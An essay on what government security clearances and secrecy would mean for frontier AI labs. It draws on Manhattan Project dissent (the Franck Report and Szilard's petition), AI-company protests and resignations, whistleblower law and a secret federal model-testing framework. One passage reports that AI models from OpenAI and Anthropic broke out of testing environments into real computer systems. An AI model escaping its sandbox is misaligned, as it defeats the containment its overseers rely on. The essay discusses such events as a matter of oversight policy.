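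The effect on internal discussion depends on whether a lab also divides its staff into compartments. Feynman's technicians at Los Alamos worked much faster once they knew what their calculations were for, but an AI engineer usually knows far more about her project than they did. Still, a researcher who cannot hear about a failed experiment in another compartment will probably sometimes repeat it. The SL5 draft would also slow experiments by requiring the lab to test and sign all code before running it on machines that hold the weights. Researchers who like to try an idea within minutes would face this delay every day.

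### Protecting weights or protecting ideas

A lab can guard its weights largely with technical controls, which make theft difficult even if the lab doesn't know whom to trust. The weights are a large file, and only some staff need direct access to the computers that hold it. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can leave those computers. In a hypothetical case where the weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need 1,000 days to get the whole file out.

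Harris and Harris say that experts could pass on some algorithmic secrets in a ten-minute conversation and save the recipient billions of dollars. Preventing this would require controlling whom researchers meet, where they travel and which jobs they take. These controls would have to cover many people, since Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands had access to the labs' most important secrets in 2024.

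He nevertheless considers ideas the more urgent concern. He thinks a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the recipe behind it, while better algorithms could be worth ten or even a hundred times more computing power. He also thinks labs can manage to keep these ideas secret, because only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms keep their formulas secret, even though an employee could explain them to a rival in an hour.

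But a lab has more than one breakthrough to protect. If it guarded 20 methods and 30 people needed the details of each, it would have to vet up to 600 people, or fewer if some worked on several methods. The number would grow as staff changed projects, because those who left a project would still know its methods. Trading firms also have rivals who want their formulas, but they seldom face a foreign intelligence service using its full powers, which Aschenbrenner expects AI labs to face.

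Aschenbrenner's answer to worries about cost is that America would do better to advance at 90% of its present speed and keep its ideas than to go at full speed and have them all stolen. That is true if labs now keep nothing secret and strict controls would keep everything secret. Between these extremes, controls increase the progress that only America has if

speed under controls × share of advances kept secret under controls > share kept secret now

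If labs already keep half their advances from China, a 10% slowdown from today's pace is worth accepting only if controls raise that share above 56%. The hypothetical lab might slow by 40% if it could not replace its 400 non-citizens, and controls would then have to keep more than 83% of advances secret. Nobody outside the labs and intelligence agencies has good evidence for any of these shares.

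Rivals also make their own discoveries. According to Harris and Harris, techniques that DeepSeek developed and published raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold. In 2024 Aschenbrenner warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That time has passed and Chinese labs remain strong competitors, but the public can't tell how much of their progress came from theft, published papers or their own research. A secret that a rival would soon discover anyway is worth much less than the weights of a finished model, but the people who know it face the same restrictions as they would if it were harder to discover.

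The best argument for clearing everyone is that it could let them talk freely with each other, as Oppenheimer's staff did at Los Alamos. A lab that clears only a few people has to keep its most valuable work from the rest. But free discussion also helps any spy who passes the vetting, as it helped Klaus Fuchs. Broad clearance would also force a lab to exclude people who can't get cleared, even if they know nothing sensitive.

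Strict vetting therefore makes much more sense for the few people who can copy the weights than for everyone who has ideas. For the rest, a lab could confirm identities, restrict access to its most valuable projects and watch for people copying documents in bulk. Watching for bulk copying might have exposed Ding sooner. None of these measures requires a citizenship test. They would leave some ideas exposed, which could be a serious mistake if one method gave a lab a long lead that no rival was close to matching. In that case the lab could share the method only with the people who need it, much as nuclear physicists held back a few papers in 1940.

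Protecting weights may become even more important relative to protecting code and training techniques. The SL5 Task Force designed its standard mainly for a lab close to automating AI research. Harris and Harris think that code and training techniques can be as important as weights, but only until AI systems do most of the research themselves. A thief who copied such a system would get an AI that can do research, as well as the research results.

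## What clearance would change for safety work, dissent and outside scrutiny

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to change how the United States would use the atomic bomb. The army had given them access to secret work, but its rules controlled whom they could warn. If a government cleared the staff of frontier labs and classified their work, anyone who found a dangerous flaw in a model would face a similar restriction.

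### The Franck Report

James Franck, who had resigned from Göttingen in 1933, chaired the group. Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic science. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement against nuclear weapons, so they proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, they expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

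Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of it, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall." A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, soon agreed.

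### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, then tried to reach President Truman. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people in Chicago signed, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, research assistants and a technician. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who signed one version as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, counts about 152 signatures on the three versions in the National Archives.

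Secrecy limited the number of signatures on Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that many people on the project did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not object to its use. At Oak Ridge, the military stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. Some who did know disagreed with Szilard. A counter-petition from Oak Ridge, preserved in his papers, called for using the weapon at once if it would save even a handful of American lives.

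Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and he gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was abroad, and an assistant put it in the secret file. According to a 1946 official memorandum quoted by Gest, sending it on would have served "no useful purpose" because the authorities had already decided and the scientists had been able to speak through the four advisers.

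Nichols also told Groves that the scientists generally supported the government's plans. In a poll at Chicago, 15% wanted whatever military use would end the war fastest, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use. Nichols added these together and got 61% in favour of using the bomb against Japan. A magazine later added the same 46% to those who wanted a demonstration in America, and got 72% in favour of a demonstration first. While the poll stayed secret, outsiders could not point out that either majority depended on how the 46% was counted.

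Gest doubts the petition could have changed Truman's mind, since the project had too much momentum by then. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that secrecy changed the outcome. It is better evidence of a problem with official channels, because everyone who handled the petition on its way to Stimson's office worked for the project it questioned.

### Secrecy and punishment after the war

After Japan surrendered, Nichols warned Szilard that "loose talk and speculation" by people from the project endangered the nation. Szilard wanted to publish the petition in *Science*. The army first agreed to release it, then made it secret again and told him that publishing it would break his employment contract with the University of Chicago. Szilard complained to the university's chancellor that the army's definition of "secret" included anything that might harm the prestige of a government activity.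 An officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. According to Gest, the petition stayed classified until 1958.

Rabinowitch got permission to publish the Franck Report in 1946, but only after changes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that officials had cut several sentences with no technical content, including one expressing the fear that other countries might come to see America as "a nascent Germany."

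Groves also looked, without success, for a way to prosecute Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard two years earlier, in case Szilard had revealed a secret. According to the museum's account, junior signers had less protection, and few of them continued in weapons work. Many could not get clearances and others refused such work on moral grounds, though the museum gives no figures. Dissent did not ruin everyone; Glenn Seaborg, a member of Franck's group, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission.

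### Letters and resignations at AI companies

AI researchers have been able to protest much more openly. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew its contract, though the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and Altman returned within days. But the board was supposed to supervise Altman, so its defeat was hardly a victory for oversight.

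In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He was still at Anthropic when he replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

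Journalists could then question Coxon. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would lead to. His warning was therefore more a forecast than a report of wrongdoing, and the public could judge it as one.

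Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. By his later account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving and to let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. They therefore could not consider whether his reason applied to them.

A researcher with a security clearance could still hold political opinions or resign, but the clearance would change what she could safely say and where she could work afterwards.

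| Action | What a cleared researcher could lawfully do | What she would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protest against a contract, as at Google | Object inside the company, or in public if the contract is public | Prosecution for revealing details of a classified contract |
| Threat to leave together, as at OpenAI | Resign and take another job | A wait for access at the new employer |
| Joint letter on policy, as in July 2026 | Sign a letter containing no secrets, after official review if her agreement requires it | Awkward questions about the other signers, especially foreigners |
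| Public resignation, like Coxon's | Resign and give her opinions | Prison for revealing classified evidence, and loss of her clearance |

Hubinger's reply shows how hard it would be to separate opinion from evidence. An official could classify the statement "My employer has no plan to control this model" because it is a fact about a project. A cautious researcher might therefore say only that "AI could be dangerous", an opinion that is much easier for readers to dismiss.

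Losing a clearance would hurt a researcher more if more employers required one. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity because he would not promise never to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He could still work elsewhere in AI, but a researcher who lost her clearance could not if every frontier lab required one.

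Compartmentalization would also reduce the number of people who could raise an alarm. Suppose that everyone who sees evidence of a serious danger has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the team, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one person reports it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each person's chance of reporting and n is the number who see the evidence. If 300 people see it, the chance is about 95%. If 30 see it, the chance is about 26%, and if fear of losing a clearance halves each person's willingness to report, it falls to 14%. Real people don't decide independently. Hubinger spoke up after Coxon did, and a few frightened colleagues can keep a whole team quiet. The sum also assumes that somebody recognizes the danger, which at Oak Ridge nobody did until Segrè's visit.

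### Reporting a danger inside classified work

A cleared researcher who finds a danger can lawfully report it to certain officials. If she works for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, a 1998 law lets her take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, she can approach the committees herself, but she must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

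The law does not count differences of opinion about public policy as urgent concerns. If managers falsified a secret test result, that would probably qualify, but a researcher's belief that the next model is too dangerous to train might not, even if she were right.

The procedure also depends on officials following it. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine both credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks, on the advice of government lawyers who said it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress eventually received the complaint, which led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring.

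A different law protects employees of ordinary Pentagon contractors. It is better suited to AI because it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. These employees can report to Congress or an inspector general, but the law makes exceptions for intelligence work. None of these routes lets anyone give classified evidence to a journalist.

Federal rules forbid an agency to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful report. A whistleblower who thinks this has happened can eventually ask a panel of three inspectors general to review her case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. She may also struggle to prove that the agency meant to punish her, as she would in court.

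Most lab employees do no classified work and have even less protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not private-sector employees. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

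Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. His office says in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill responds to company secrecy agreements that discourage staff from talking to the federal government, including Congress. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The protection for reporting dangers matters most for safety researchers because the danger need not involve a crime.

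The bill has supporters in both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that endorse it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Sayidali and colleagues want a stronger version. The present bill would help future whistleblowers like Kokotajlo at private labs more than someone whose evidence the government had classified.

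### A safety test that outsiders cannot read

The US government already has one secret process for judging frontier models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let officials test their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House finished the detailed framework by early August but had not published it in mid-September, when CBS News reported on it. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, and nobody has to publish the results. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive," but customers can learn very little about the model from that comment.

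Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the framework is about cyberattacks, and that the test for which models are dangerous enough to need review is classified. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since a detailed test of how well a model breaks into computers could show criminals what to try. Semafor adds that the government wants to understand early what new models can do for its own cyber operations and defences, which it would naturally keep private.

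These reasons apply to the test questions and some of the results, but they don't explain why the whole framework has to be secret. A driving examiner can keep the route secret while publishing the rules and the standard for passing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly saw a draft of the framework and won a concession about testing during development, so the companies under review influenced rules that independent researchers could not read. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and outsiders cannot examine the reasons for that choice either.

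Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They wanted a public reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Semafor compares AI models with medicines and cars, which regulators do not approve by secret methods, but it doubts that officials are hiding much, since nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

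If that is right, secrecy does a different kind of harm. Customers may assume that a model which passed a government review is safer than the review could show, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to correct that impression by pointing out what the review missed.

### The case for clearing safety staff

Clearances could also improve safety work. An evaluator without one can check whether a model writes malicious software, but she may not know whether the software would get past a power grid's defences, or whether a foreign government already has something better. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons, because an uncleared evaluator cannot lawfully receive the secret information she would need to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one. Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons specialists on such evaluations since 2024.

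Outside scrutiny of frontier labs is already limited. Companies decide which outsiders may test an unreleased model and what those outsiders may publish. A cleared government inspector with a legal right of entry might learn far more than an academic does from a company's published report. The public would lose out only if classification hid things that companies now reveal, but those disclosures have been important. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Members of Congress from both parties responded with bills, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If those tests had been classified, the companies might not have been free to tell anyone but officials.

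State control might also slow the race between companies. Coxon told Axios that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners," and a government that merged the labs into one project would end their competition with each other, though not with China. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor and still worked at great speed, and it continued after the surrender of Germany, the rival that had prompted it.

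### One project or several

Researchers at Forethought, a British research organization, tentatively conclude that a single Western project to build AI that matches people at most tasks would be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are unsure whether it would make the race safer, since competition at home would fall but China might race harder against an openly national effort. They are also unsure whether it would improve security, because one project could protect itself better but would be a more attractive target.

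Competition between labs limits what each one can do. If one lab's model serves its owners' political interests, customers can compare it with other models, and staff who object can move to another lab. In a single secret project, a small group of officials and managers might have the only access to the most capable AI. Small groups in power have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse or tell outsiders. If AI systems did most of the work, including the research, the group would need fewer people.

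Supporters of a national project can reply that an elected government has a better claim to control such a technology than a few company executives do. Congress could cut off the project's money, and courts could hear cases about it. That is a strong reply if those institutions know what the project is doing. Most members of Congress did not know what the Manhattan Project was doing. As a senator, Truman led a committee investigating waste in the war effort, and he agreed not to look into the project when Stimson asked him. He learned its purpose only after he became president.

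A government could clear a few people at each of several labs and leave the companies competing, rather than combine them into a single project. This would avoid most of the danger Forethought describes. The danger would grow if the clearances also gave the government power to decide which labs could continue, particularly after the Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for its contract terms.

### Ways to keep warnings possible

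Cleared outside reviewers could check work that the public cannot see. JASON, a group of academics who keep their university jobs, has advised the US government on classified problems since 1960. Such reviewers are less likely than employees to fear for their careers, but they still need clearances, and an agency that disliked their conclusions might stop inviting them or withdraw their access. Fixed terms would help. So would a right to report to Congress as well as the agency, because a director can block a correction, as Livermore's did with its X-ray laser.

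Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license independent organizations to assess private labs, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," WLRN reports. Companies would also have to publish information about their models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Reviewers could then warn someone with the power to act. The secretary could also abuse that power, so a company would need a quick way to challenge a suspension.

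A protected channel for staff would have to bypass the programme's managers. Szilard's petition went through three managers. A better system would give a researcher a dated receipt, set a deadline for a reply and let her take the complaint to cleared congressional staff if none came by then. It would cover serious dangers whether or not they were illegal, and the people receiving complaints would need enough technical knowledge to assess them. Investigating mistaken and malicious complaints would take time, but that seems acceptable for a project whose failures could harm people outside it.

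Independent appeals would make the channel safer to use. The current panel of inspectors general can only recommend that an agency restore a clearance. Congress could let such a panel order it, or let a judge with access to the file decide whether the agency had retaliated. An agency would object that it might have to trust someone it considers dangerous. The law could partly meet that objection by awarding the researcher pay and compensation without restoring her access to secrets, but she would still lose her research.

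Finally, a government could make safety findings public by default. It would publish what it tested, the standard it used, whether the model met that standard, and whether any reviewer disagreed. It would withhold the test questions and details that would help an attacker. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to fix them before publishing. A similar delay could work for many flaws in AI models, though some may have no fix.

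Officials would need to give a written reason for keeping a finding secret and set a date for reviewing that decision. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information already forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment, which seems to rule out the army's 1945 concern for prestige as a reason. But outsiders cannot challenge the secrecy of a finding they don't know exists, so the rule needs an inspector who can read the withheld findings and order their release.
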